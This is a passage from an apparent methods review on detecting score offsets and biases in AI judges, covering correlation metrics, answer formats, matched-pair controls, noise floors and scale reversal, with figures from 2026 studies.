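Many evaluations of vision-language judges rely on Pearson and Spearman correlations. *VIF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, validates its judges on 168 images. GPT-5's ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.78 and a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with human ratings, close to the 0.80 and 0.78 between humans. This is good evidence that GPT-5 orders the images much as people do. But both correlations would have been the same if GPT-5 had scored every image one point higher.

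*LoViF 2026 Challenge on Human-oriented Semantic Image Quality Assessment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that ranked entries by a weighted combination of the Pearson and Spearman correlations. The paper says this favours methods that are "accurate in absolute score prediction". It does not, because adding the same amount to every score changes neither correlation. The winning team fine-tuned three Qwen3-VL models to maximise the Pearson correlation and to put pairs of images in the right order. Neither goal depends on the overall level of the scores, so the team then stretched the models' outputs to fit the range from 0 to 5. Stretching them to fit 2 to 3 instead would have left the winning margin unchanged.

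A model's scores can correlate with human scores and still be much too low. Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, had GPT-4o grade models' descriptions of scientific figures from 0 to 100. On 120 descriptions that people had also graded, GPT-4o's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.68 with the human scores but were on average 15.0 points lower. Mistral Large 3's scores had a correlation of 0.80 and were on average 9.8 points lower. For comparison, two people who graded the same description differed by 7.6 points on average.

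A high correlation also doesn't make a large offset less likely. In *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 16 models rate how badly generated videos violated the laws of physics. They split the models into the eight that assigned the most error and the eight that assigned the least, and the two halves had almost the same average correlation with human ratings. Among the eight that assigned the least error, the correlations ranged from 0.163 for GLM-4.6V-Thinking to 0.422 for Seed-2.0-Lite-Thinking. Before computing the correlations, they fitted each model's scores to the human scale so that a model's habits in using the scale would not count against it.

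A cue that appears on only some of the images usually lowers the correlation very little. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 and a random half of the images carry a logo that adds half a point to the rating. A perfect correlation would fall to 0.98, and a more realistic correlation of 0.75 would fall to 0.74. With 168 images, the margin of error around a correlation of 0.75 is about ±0.07, so a drop of 0.01 would go unnoticed.

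A simple way to detect an offset is to report the average signed difference between the model's scores and the human ones. *ImagenWorld (2026)*, another benchmark for image generators, reports this difference alongside its rank correlations. For visual defects such as unreadable text, the difference was positive, so the judge was too lenient. The signed difference can still miss compression because the errors can average to zero, as they did in the example with five images.

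Another option is an intraclass correlation for absolute agreement, which falls when one rater scores higher than another. *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that make charts, chooses this measure to compare human and AI graders because Pearson correlation measures only linear association. However, the paper gives the formula for consistency, which leaves out the term for differences between raters' averages, so adding ten points to all of one grader's scores does not change the result. The researchers may have used the right version in their software, but a reader who copied the formula would miss an offset.

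### What "within one point" allows

Some researchers count a model's score as correct if it is within one point of the human score, which is sensible when human raters often disagree by a point. But if a model matched the human score on every image and a cue then raised all its scores by one point, accuracy within one point would stay at 100 per cent, while exact accuracy would fall to zero.

The measure is also insensitive to small shifts in less accurate models, because a shift moves some scores into the allowed range as it moves others out. An upward shift pushes out some scores that were almost a point too high, but this is partly offset by scores that were just over a point too low and now fall within range. If errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, about 68 per cent fall within one point. A shift of a quarter of a point lowers this by only 1.5 percentage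 points, and a shift of half a point lowers it by 5.8.

Kumar and colleagues report both kinds of measure for three judges on a five-point scale:

| Judge | Within one point of the human score | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 75.1% | +0.38 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | 76.1% | +0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.3% | −0.05 |

LLaVA-Critic and Phi-4 have almost the same share of ratings within one point, although LLaVA-Critic's ratings are too high by more than a third of a point on average and Phi-4's by less than a tenth. Gemini has the smallest average error but also the smallest share within one point, because its individual errors are larger. The order changes again when the models are ranked by correlation, with Gemini highest of the three at 0.459 and Phi-4 lowest at 0.303. In clinical scoring, a high share of GPT-5's scores for clock drawings were within one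 point, even though the scores were systematically pulled towards the middle of the scale.

### Choosing the better of two images

Instead of asking a model for a score, one can show it two images and ask which is better. *NTIRE 2026 The 3rd Restore Any Image Model (RAIM) Challenge* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) set contestants this task with pairs of high-quality photographs. The format avoids some problems of numeric scales, but it can hide a shift completely.

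Suppose the model in effect scores images A and B separately and picks the higher score. If a cue adds *g* to both:

difference = (A + g) − (B + g) = A − B

The shift cancels and the choice stays the same, however large *g* is. If only B carries the cue, the shift remains:

difference = A − (B + g) = (A − B) − g

The model now picks B whenever A is better by less than *g*. This is the cut-off argument applied to the difference between two images, with the cut-off at zero. For random pairs from the worked example, a cue worth half a point reverses 11.6 per cent of choices. For pairs selected to be similar, with differences that have a standard deviation of only 0.5, it reverses 34 per cent. A contest between high-quality images probably resembles the second case, so it should be fairly sensitive to a cue on one image but unaffected by the same cue on both. This follows from the arithmetic,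 but a model that compares two images directly might behave differently.

An offset also cancels out when researchers use a judge's average scores to compare two systems, provided it is equal for both. They sometimes rely on this. Oamen and colleagues, for instance, write that GPT-4o's low scores do not change how the models rank, but the offset differed between models. GPT-4o scored Gemma 3 27B 9.4 points lower than human graders did and GPT-5.2 25.6 points lower, which understated any lead GPT-5.2 had over Gemma by 16.2 points. The claim about rankings also fits poorly with their data. The rank correlation between GPT-4o and the human graders was 0.80, which with four models and no ties means that two models next to each other in the ranking had swapped places.

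*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) gives a less certain example. An AI judge scored outputs from GPT models 0.33 points higher than people did and outputs from Claude models 0.15 points higher. On average, people rated the GPT outputs 0.12 points above the Claude outputs, while the judge rated them 0.29 points above. The part of the offset shared by both sets of outputs cancelled in this comparison, but the rest more than doubled the difference. That increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

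### Recovering a shift from discrete answers

Discrete answers can reveal a shift if researchers collect enough of the right ones. Shalankin therefore goes too far in contrasting discrete tests with continuous ratings as if the answer format were the problem.

A pass rate can reveal a small shift if many items score near the cut-off. If the cut-off is 5 and all 60 images in a test originally scored between 5 and 5.5, a fall of half a point would turn every pass into a fail. But a researcher needs the model's numeric scores to choose such images, and anyone who has those scores can measure the shift by subtraction.

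The shift can also be estimated from the pass rates. In the worked example, a pass rate of 89.44 per cent puts the mean 1.25 standard deviations above the cut-off, and a pass rate of 79.77 per cent puts it 0.83 above. Multiplying the difference of 0.42 by the standard deviation of 1.2 gives the half-point shift. But this method requires knowing the shape and spread of the distribution, and it is unreliable when nearly every image passes. At a cut-off of 3, the estimate would depend on about two failures per thousand images without the logo and six with it.

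A better solution is to use several cut-offs. If ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 10, the average rating is exactly:

average = 1 + share at 2 or higher + share at 3 or higher + … + share at 10

An image rated 4, for example, counts towards the first three shares, and adding the 1 gives 4. The shift in the average is therefore the sum of the changes in the nine pass rates. With all scores in the worked example rounded down to whole numbers, the nine changes add up to 0.50, the full shift. The change in the pass rate at a cut-off of 3 accounts for less than a hundredth of it.

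The three sentiment labels in *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* likewise act as two cut-offs, so the test can measure an average shift in sentiment even though the model never writes a number. Marking each label only as right or wrong would remove much of that ability. Because there are just two cut-offs, the test can still miss a change too small to move a sentence from one label to the next.

Label probabilities can reveal even shifts that don't change any decisions. If a logo lowers the probability of "pass" from 0.95 to 0.85 on every image, every image still passes, but the average probability falls by ten percentage points. Label probabilities are less useful for models that put nearly all their probability on one answer, as Gemini 2.5 Flash usually did in Kumar and colleagues' tests.

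## The same bias tested with choices and with numbers

Shalankin's contrast between discrete tests and continuous ratings implies that a model should show more of the same bias when it answers with a number than when it picks from a few options. The cut-off argument supports this if the model forms a score and someone then records it more coarsely, because replacing "$104,000" with "above $100,000" can only lose information. But a model that has to pick an option may never form a score, and a cue may influence its choice more or less than it would influence a number. Only experiments can settle this, and the results so far conflict.

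### Three questions about the same faces

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models about the same faces in three ways. They started with 48 real photographs of chief executives, doctors, lawyers, teachers, nurses and cooks, eight of each. With an AI image editor, they changed the face in each photograph to make ten versions, a man and a woman from each of five racial groups. They call the 480 images FOCUS and the tests built on them REFLECT. Versions of the same photograph differed about six times as much inside the face region as outside it, but the editing also unintentionally changed the facial expression in about 12 per cent of the images.

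The five models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 90B and DeepSeek-VL2, although not all appear in every result. In the forced-choice task, Chen and colleagues showed a model two versions of one photograph and asked it to pick the person who seemed to have the higher income, who seemed better educated, or whom it would feel more comfortable asking for directions. They showed each pair in both orders and kept an answer only if the model picked the same person both times.

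The choices about income were one-sided. Averaged over all pairs of groups, the preferred group won 93 per cent of comparisons for Gemini, 92 for GPT-5, 89 for Llama and 88 for Qwen. A model with no preference would score about 56 per cent, because each pair of groups met at most 48 times and chance alone usually puts one of them ahead. Men usually beat women, and Black women often lost to almost every other group. When asked whom to approach for directions, the models tended to choose women, and the preferred group won only 68 to 79 per cent of comparisons.

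In the bracket task, a model received one photograph and estimated either the person's salary, using six brackets from below $20,000 to above $100,000, or their education, using four levels. GPT-5, Gemini, Llama and Qwen all chose higher salaries for men than for women on average, and lower salaries for most non-White groups than for White people. GPT-5 and Llama rated women as more educated than men, while Qwen rated men as more educated. DeepSeek often gave the same answer whatever the image, so its averages were of little use for measuring bias.

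For the dollar task, the model played a hiring manager. It received a photograph, a job title and a short biography, and recommended a salary as a whole number. The researchers combined every photograph with 50 biographies for the same occupation, for 24,000 combinations in total. They report results for Llama, GPT-5 and Gemini. The race and gender gaps in recommended salary varied with the model and the occupation. They were largest for chief executives, where some models recommended much less for non-White candidates. Gender gaps were usually smaller than race gaps.

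The table compares the three tasks. An effect counts as clear if its 95 per cent range excludes zero or, in the dollar task, if p is below 0.05. Each result covers one model and, in the first two tasks, one question.

| Task | What the prompt asks | What the model sees | Clear gender effects | Clear race effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which person others would judge to be richer, better educated or safer | Two versions of a photograph | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
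| Brackets | What this person earns, or what education they have | One photograph | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Dollars | What to pay this candidate | One photograph, a job title and a biography | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

These counts do not support the prediction, because the effects were clearest in the forced choice and least clear in the dollar amounts. The counts for dollar amounts may be too low, because gaps in opposite directions cancel when occupations are pooled. When each occupation was tested separately, race had a clear effect in 10 of 18 cases and gender in 3, where chance would produce about one.

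Chen and colleagues also measured how much each group's distribution of bracket answers differed from the overall distribution. By this measure, both gender and race had an effect in all eight cases. But noise alone pushes this measure above zero, so a range that excludes zero is weak evidence of an effect.

### Why the forced choice came out strongest

The forced choice compared two versions of one photograph that differed in little except the face. In the earlier formula for choosing between images, this means A and B have the same quality and the difference between them is *g*. This puts every pair exactly at the cut-off, where even a tiny shift decides the outcome.

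Suppose a model values men $500 higher than women on average, with a standard deviation of $250 across pairs. Men would win 98 per cent of comparisons. If the model valued men $5,000 higher on average, with a standard deviation of $5,000, they would win only 84 per cent. A win rate measures how consistent a preference is, so a model can choose men almost every time even when the difference in dollars is small.

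The forced-choice prompt also invited stereotypes. Its instructions were to approximate how people in society might judge others by appearance, "even if these judgments may reflect stereotypes or be socially undesirable". A model that picks the White man as the higher earner may be answering this question correctly, because race and gender do affect how society judges people and are therefore relevant cues here. The result shows that the models have learned the stereotypes and will reproduce them on request, which is not a bias in the sense defined earlier.

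The bracket prompt has a milder version of this problem, because the question is what a person earns, and men earn more than women on average. Race and gender are plainly irrelevant to the question only in the dollar task.

The biography in the dollar task probably weakened the effect of the face, because it gave the model evidence about the candidate's experience, and a rater with better evidence should give less weight to appearance. The weak gender effect might therefore come from the biography rather than the numeric format. Chen and colleagues did not ask for brackets with a biography or for dollars without one, so these data can't separate the two explanations.

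### The bracket above $100,000

The brackets may still have hidden some differences. Many doctors, lawyers and chief executives in the United States earn more than $100,000, and the top bracket has no upper limit. If a model estimates that one chief executive earns $300,000 and another $240,000, it will put both in the top bracket, and the results will not show the 20 per cent gap.

Brackets can instead exaggerate a gap when the two figures fall on either side of a boundary. Chen and colleagues convert each bracket to its midpoint before averaging, so $98,000 becomes $90,000. The top bracket is open-ended and has no midpoint, but if it counts as, say, $110,000, then $102,000 becomes $110,000, and the gap grows from 4 per cent to 22 per cent.

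The dollar results fit the idea that the top bracket hid differences above $100,000, because the largest gaps were for chief executives, whose recommended amounts are the most likely to exceed that figure. But the race effect for chief executives was clear only for Llama (p = 0.019), not for GPT-5 (p = 0.133) or Gemini (p = 0.478). A few very large recommendations can produce a big average gap that is statistically unreliable.

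The bracket prompt also contained no biography and, in the published wording, no job title, so a model might have placed some chief executives below $100,000 based on appearance alone. In a small additional test with photographs of software developers, another well-paid group, Qwen still put men in higher brackets than women. The paper does not report how often each model chose the top bracket for each occupation, so we can't tell how many answers that bracket affected.

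### Exam questions, grades and salary advice

Research on text models fits the predicted pattern more closely. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B on three tasks, using prompts that assigned the model or the user an identity such as "female", "Hispanic" or "refugee".

In the first task, the model took on the identity and answered 1,800 multiple-choice exam questions in 18 subjects. The researchers compared pairs of identities in each subject, in 720 tests overall. Five differences were significant, and two remained so after correction for multiple testing. Each test used only 100 questions and could easily have missed a small bias. But the paper's figures, added up across all subjects, also give nearly equal totals for women and men. Claude answered 1,203 questions correctly as a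 woman and 1,202 as a man, and GPT-4o Mini answered 1,263 and 1,256.

Next, the user stated an identity, proposed an answer to an exam question and asked whether it was correct. The paper calls this grading, but the model could reply only "yes" or "no", so this was another test with choices. In every case with a significant difference, the model accepted answers from women more often than the same answers from men, sometimes even when the answers were wrong.

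Only the last task had a numeric answer. The user asked what salary to request for a junior or senior job in one of five fields in Denver, and the model replied with a dollar amount. Of 400 comparisons between identities, 111 (27.8 per cent) were significant, where about 20 would be expected by chance. The share ranged from 21 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 34 per cent for Mixtral.

Sorokovikova and colleagues then combined the identities that had received the highest figures into one persona and those that had received the lowest into another. The advised figure was significantly higher for the "male Asian expatriate" than for the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. This result describes an extreme case, because they chose the two personas based on the earlier results.

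Bias was much easier to see in the salary advice than in the exam, but the numeric format may not be the reason. An exam question has a correct answer, and identity has little influence when the model can already produce it. There is no single correct salary to request, so identity can influence the advice more. The yes-or-no task also showed bias in a consistent direction, even though it used no numbers.

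The salary test was more sensitive for a statistical reason too. It compared 30 repeated answers to one prompt with 30 to another. If a model nearly always advises $95,000 in one case and $96,000 in the other, the one per cent difference will be highly significant.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems in *Before a Human Reads the Name* by asking several questions about the same candidates. They gave five text models 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. Each model acted as both a regular recruiter and a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was 0.98 to 2.82 per cent higher for the male versions. The jobs the same models recommended for men tilted only slightly towards management.

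This result is the best support for the prediction, since a model could easily rate a candidate one per cent lower and still suggest the same jobs. But suggesting jobs and giving a salary are different tasks, so the two tests differed in more than the format of the answer. The male and female versions also used different descriptions, such as "technical lead" and "people manager". Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for only about a third to three fifths of the salary gap.

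### When choices show more than numbers

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) comes closest to changing only the format. Three small text models answered 360 questions about gender from BBQ, a benchmark of short stories that each end in a question such as "Who is bad at math?" In one format, the model chose between the boy, the girl and "undetermined". In another, it rated its agreement with a statement such as "The boy is bad at math" on scales with 2 to 10 points.

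Multiple choice showed the strongest and most consistent stereotypes. On the agreement scales, the average bias was near zero for stories that did not contain the answer, because ratings in opposite directions cancelled out. The researchers conclude that the scales can hide stereotypes.

There is also a more innocent explanation. Suppose a story gives no evidence about either child, and the model strongly disagrees with the statement that the boy is bad at maths and with the same statement about the girl. The paper's scoring appears to treat disagreement as the reverse of agreement, so one rating would count as a strong stereotype and the other as a strong counter-stereotype. The two average to zero, which is the right result for a model that refuses to guess. Merzlyakova and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring cannot distinguish such a refusal from a real bias. They also note that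 rating one statement is a different task from choosing between two people, since a model can agree with both statements or neither.

A model's numeric ratings and its multiple-choice answers can even show bias in opposite directions. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) had eleven text models rate descriptions of people. One task asked how likely the model, as a landlord, would be to invite an applicant to a viewing, on a scale from 1 to 5. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B rated trans women 0.15 points higher than men, while human respondents rated them 0.21 points lower. On BBQ's multiple-choice questions about gender identity, the same model leaned towards stereotypes. It scored 15.5, where 0 means no preference and 100 means a stereotypical answer every time.

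Weeber and colleagues suspect that explicit words such as "trans" trigger socially desirable answers that models learned in training. That may be part of the explanation, but BBQ questions often name the groups too. Being trans is irrelevant to whether someone should be invited to a viewing, so the shift in favour of trans women in the landlord ratings is also a magnitude bias, just as a shift against them would be.

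### Wording and the quality of a movement

The clearest contrary case for vision-language models concerns judging how well people perform physical movements. *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?* (Monte e Freitas, Henriques and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, two versions of Qwen3-VL and two modes of InternVL3.5 on images or videos of people exercising, skating and diving. For the exercises, the models answered questions about form or identified errors. They gave numeric scores for skating (−5 to 5) and diving (0 to 10).

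The cue was the wording of technical guidelines in the prompt. Positive guidelines described correct form ("The trunk should be parallel to the calf"), and negative ones described the corresponding mistake. On two of the three exercise collections, the models judged the form correct more often with positive guidelines than with negative ones. On the third, where the task was to detect errors, the effect reversed. Average scores for skating and diving often barely changed.

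Monte e Freitas and colleagues suggest that wording has more influence when a model interprets questions and instructions than when it produces a number. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot test it because no performance received both a classification and a score. The two kinds of answer came from different activities, and the guidelines for a squat may matter differently from those for a dive.

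The sizes of the effects are also hard to compare. For exercises, the researchers measured the change in the share of answers that indicated correct form. For skating and diving, they measured the change in the average score after rescaling it to run from 0 to 1. A cut-off can make a shift look larger if most scores lie close to it. Suppose a model's underlying scores on that scale follow a normal distribution centred on the cut-off, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The density at the cut-off is then about 4, and a shift of 0.03 changes about 12 per cent of decisions:

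0.03 × 4 = 0.12

The wording would have the same effect on the underlying scores in both tasks, but the classification result would look four times as large.

Individual scores may also have moved more than the averages did. The rank correlation between Gemini's diving scores and the judges' scores was 0.10 with positive guidelines and −0.02 with negative ones. Some of that difference may be random, because Gemini ran at a setting that makes its answers vary. To measure the effect of wording on individual scores, the researchers would have to compare the two ratings of each dive and subtract the amount that ratings vary when the same prompt is repeated.

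The same experiment also showed a bias toward favorable ratings in both formats. On most of the collections, the models rated form as correct more often than it was correct in the reference answers, and their average scores were too high.

### Getting direction and size from choices

Researchers learn more from choices when they record the direction of each change. *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* does this with a signed average of sentiment labels. Each of its 100 short test sentences mixed positive and negative words, and the researchers coloured one kind or the other in six colours at three strengths.

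Compared with black text, Qwen2-VL-7B's average rose by up to 0.42 when the positive words were green or blue and fell by up to 0.48 when the negative words were red, a range of 0.90. LLaVA-Mistral-7B's range was only 0.04, from −0.01 to +0.03. With 100 sentences, a change of 0.03 is equivalent to three labels moving up by one step. Counting changed labels would also have shown that Qwen2-VL was far more sensitive, but not that the colours moved its answers in opposite directions.

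The researchers also repeated the test with longer sentences, with positive words in one half and negative words in the other. Qwen2-VL's range fell to 0.000 because the model always gave the label that matched the second half. Colour may have stopped influencing the model, or may have changed the label probabilities without changing any label. The range for IDEFICS2-8B rose from 0.52 to 0.78, so longer sentences do not weaken the effect in every model.

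Repeated choices can also produce a graded result. In *StylisticBias* (2026), models chose between two contrasting descriptions of a person in an image. Each model made each choice 12 times, with three random seeds for each of four arrangements of the options. Averaging the 12 answers gives the share that favored one description, in steps of one twelfth. A share of one half is ambiguous, because a model that always picks the first option gets the same result as one with no preference. Researchers can tell the two apart only by looking at the answers for each arrangement separately.

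### Changing only the answer format

None of these experiments changed only the format, so they cannot show whether numbers or choices are more sensitive to bias in general. But they show that a result from one task may not hold for another. In Merzlyakova and colleagues' tests, for example, Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three models in multiple choice and the least biased when it answered in its own words.

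FOCUS would be a good basis for a cleaner test. Researchers could give a model the same photograph, biography and hiring role every time, and change only the final request. The model would name a salary, pick a bracket or, with two photographs, pick the candidate who should be paid more. The researchers could then sort the dollar answers into the same brackets. If the gap between men and women were the same in the sorted answers as in the brackets the model picked, the brackets would only have made the answers less precise. If the gaps differed by more than noise could explain, the format would have changed how the model responded to the face.

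The dollar answers would also predict which candidate the model should pick in each forced choice. If a model named the same salary for both candidates but consistently picked the man, it would have a bias that did not show up in its salary answers.

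## Isolating a shift from everything else

A test of whether a logo changes ratings must change only the logo, just as a test of the answer format must change only the format. In practice, other things often change too, and they can create a false shift or hide a real one.

### Matched pairs

The basic comparison is a matched pair, two inputs that are identical except for the cue. A researcher who instead compares photographs that happen to contain logos with photographs that do not may mistake some other difference between them for an effect of the logo. Even two photographs of the same scene differ too much. In *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (2026), a vision-language model rated street scenes on twelve perceptual qualities. Reordering the questions moved its scores by 0.53 points on average, and photographing the same spot on a later visit moved them more. It is safer to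 edit the cue into a copy of the same image file.

The copy and the original also need the same file format and compression. When Shalankin compressed street photographs to a JPEG quality of 30, Qwen3-VL-4B's average score rose by 0.69 points. If the edited copies are more compressed than the originals, an effect of compression may be mistaken for an effect of the logo. The model's settings also need to be the same for both images. When the model answered without reasoning first, its average score on clean images differed by 0.70 points between two experimental configurations that Shalankin compared.

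*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers of commercial models may replace the model behind a name without telling users. If a researcher has a model rate all the clean images in March and all the images with logos in April, an update in between will look like a bias. Alternating between the two conditions prevents this.

### Neutral controls

Printing something on an image also covers part of it and changes its composition. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, asked models how well generated images matched their prompts, then added plain black borders to the images. GPT-4.1-mini's average score rose in all five image categories, by 2.3 to 17.1 per cent. For indoor scenes, the borders raised it from 1.38 to 1.61, while printing a keyword from the prompt on the image raised it only to 1.49. If the researchers had put the keyword inside a border and compared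 the result only with the original, they could have mistaken the border's effect for the keyword's.

A neutral control includes everything except the content under study. If that content is a printed number, the control is a box of the same size with no number. The table gives invented averages for such an experiment on a 0–10 scale.

| Version of each photograph | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.0 |
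| Empty box | 5.6 |
| Box with "2" | 4.9 |
| Box with "5" | 5.5 |
| Box with "8" | 6.2 |
| Original, blurred | 4.5 |

The empty box alone lowers the rating by 0.4 points. The printed 8 therefore seems to add only 0.2 points when compared with the original photograph, but it adds 0.6 when compared with the empty box. The printed 5 seems to lower the original's rating by half a point, but nearly all of that drop comes from the box. The box's effect may not be a bias, since a white rectangle makes a photograph less attractive. An empty box can also look like censorship or a printing error, so it is better to use two or three different controls.

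Shalankin reports no version with an empty box, but comparing the six numbered versions of each photograph partly controls for the box's effect. MiniCPM-V-4's scores fell by 1.93 points with a printed 0 and rose by 1.04 with a printed 8. The box cannot easily explain this 2.97-point difference, but it may have raised or lowered both scores.

The neutral control for a sentence in the prompt is an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. Ouaari and colleagues did not include this control when they tested notes about medical images. On one set of mammograms, InternVL-8B's scores rose by 95.62 per cent on average across all types of note. Some of those notes were unflattering, about old devices and medical students, so the model may have been reacting mainly to the presence of a note. Adding a neutral note, such as "Note that this was taken on a Tuesday", would help to test that.

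### Cue strengths, wording and a yardstick

Testing a single cue strength can hide a cue's effect. In the invented experiment, the average rating with a printed 5 differs from the average with an empty box by only 0.1, because 5 is close to the average rating and pulls some scores up and others down. The effect is visible with a printed 2 or 8. If the shift grows with cue strength, it is also less likely to be an editing artifact. But a real effect may not grow gradually, since a faint logo might not change a model's ratings at all, while a legible one has its full effect.

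Using only one wording can make a result seem more general than it is. Shalankin printed the number in four ways, including "Score: X/10" and "Another person rated this X/10". A bare "X/10" had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B, so a researcher who tested only that version would have thought the model was immune. The prompt's wording and question order also need to be counterbalanced, with each version used equally often with and without the cue. Otherwise an effect of question order, like the 0.53 points in the street study, could be mistaken for an effect of the cue. When Hwang and colleagues had a model choose between two images, they showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

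The last element is a change that should affect the rating, such as the blur in Shalankin's experiment. Without it, a model that rates every image 7 would look perfectly robust, because its ratings never shift. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had 26 models rate answers to questions about images on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after a change to the input. LLaVA-Critic-72B had the most stable scores in three of the four tests where the change should not have mattered. But when a black image replaced the original, its scores fell by only 15 per cent of the possible amount, or about one point for an answer that had scored 8. Gemini 3 Pro was almost as stable in those four tests, but its scores fell by 91 per cent of the possible amount with the black image. LLaVA-Critic's scores were stable at least partly because they depended so little on the image.

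A judge that avoids one end of the scale causes a milder version of the problem. In *CoMPASS* (2026), two judges scored how much chatbots' replies encouraged users to treat the chatbots as companions, in both test and control conversations. One judge rarely gave a 0 and averaged 1.207 on the controls, while the other averaged 0.289. The higher baseline shrank some differences between test and control conversations and reversed others.

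Comparing a bias with the effect of a real change in image quality also helps show how large the bias is. In Ouaari and colleagues' experiment, pixelating the images lowered scores by 20.6 per cent on average, while the note about an old device lowered them by 14.7 per cent, about 70 per cent as much. The comparison fails if a model doesn't respond sensibly to the damage. For example, InternVL-14B rated one set of mammograms 31.4 per cent higher after the researchers added noise to them.

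### Why temperature zero is not enough

A researcher also needs to measure the noise floor, which is how much scores vary when the same input is rated again under the same conditions. This is necessary even at a temperature of zero, because identical requests often still produce different scores. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one.

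The main reason is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes requests from many users in batches, and that a different batch size can change the order in which numbers are added. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted by Willison (2025), identified varying server load, which changes the batch size, as the primary cause of differing answers. The company wrote software that removes this dependence and got identical outputs from Qwen3-8B in 1,000 runs, but the software reduced processing speed by about 61.5 per cent, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). *Same Request,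 Different Answer* (2026) examines another cause, the reuse of stored calculations for the start of a prompt, which can change answers even when a server handles one request at a time.

The initial differences are tiny, but they can change the written score by a full point when two ratings are almost equally probable. The weighted mean is less affected, but it still varies because the token probabilities vary, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) emphasises.

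The noise floor depends on the model and the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which tested text judges, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced GPT-4o-mini's rate of changed verdicts from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026) had models compare each pair of images three times, and Claude's answers varied for only 1 to 2 per cent of pairs.

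A rating can have a low noise floor and still be unreliable, because it can depend on arbitrary choices about the prompt. In the street study, repeated requests at temperature zero differed by only 0.011 points, while reordering the questions had about fifty times that effect. A cue that shifted those ratings by 0.1 points would be far above the noise floor but would still have a smaller effect than question order.

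The noise floor matters most for measures based on absolute shifts, where noise alone can look like a bias. Lee and colleagues measure stability in this way:

stability = 1 − absolute change in score ÷ largest possible change

The variance between repeated runs averaged 0.8 across the judges, a standard deviation of about 0.9. If the noise is normally distributed, two ratings of the same input differ by about one point on average. For an answer that scored 8, the largest possible change is 7, so noise alone would lower stability to about 0.86. Average stability after harmless image transformations was 0.835, so if each comparison used a single run per version, noise could explain most of the apparent instability. Noise cannot explain the 0.869 stability of LLaVA-Critic-7B, whose variance between runs was 0.0.

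### Reversing the scale

A study of text judges from November 2026 shows how to subtract a noise floor. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested whether judges follow the meaning of a scale or have habits tied to the numbers. Seven judges scored the same responses three times at temperature zero:

1. With the normal scale, on which 5 means excellent.
2. With a reversed scale, on which 1 means excellent and the criteria stay the same.
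3. With the normal scale again.

The researchers subtracted each reversed score from 6, so that a 1 became a 5, and calculated:

reversal agreement = share of responses with the same score in runs 1 and 2

repeat agreement = share of responses with the same score in runs 1 and 3

excess disagreement = repeat agreement − reversal agreement

The table shows five of the judges on SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries. The last column comes from unrounded figures.

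| Judge | Reversal agreement | Repeat agreement | Excess disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 0.819 | 0.862 | 0.042 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.808 | 0.977 | 0.169 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.779 | 0.806 | 0.027 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.705 | 0.782 | 0.077 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.652 | 0.901 | 0.249 |

Reversing the scale affects Gemma's scores more than gpt-5.4's, although the two models have about the same reversal agreement. Gemma almost always repeats its scores when nothing changes, so most of its disagreement after reversal is due to the scale. gpt-5.4's scores change nearly as often without the reversal. On MT-Bench, which used a ten-point scale, Gemma had the highest reversal agreement of the seven judges (0.623) and also the largest excess disagreement (0.333).

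Kim and colleagues found excess disagreement in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. In 25 of them, the entire 95 per cent interval was above zero and the estimate exceeded 0.02, which the researchers treat as the smallest difference that matters in practice.

The subtraction does not separate bias from noise perfectly. A judge that picked scores at random would have no excess disagreement, because it would agree with itself equally rarely in both comparisons. Noise can also differ between normal and reversed runs. When Kim and colleagues repeated the reversed run for gpt-4o-mini on part of SummEval, the two reversed runs agreed 86.6 per cent of the time, against 90.2 per cent for the two normal runs. Using the average of these two rates as the baseline lowered the excess from 25.2 to 23.4 percentage points. The measure counts only exact matches, so it does not show the direction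 or size of a shift.

### Averaging both directions

As a remedy, Kim and colleagues average the normal score and the converted reversed score. This works perfectly for a judge that simply prefers high numbers. If *q* is the right score on a five-point scale and the judge adds *d* to whatever number it should write:

normal score: q + d

reversed score: (6 − q) + d

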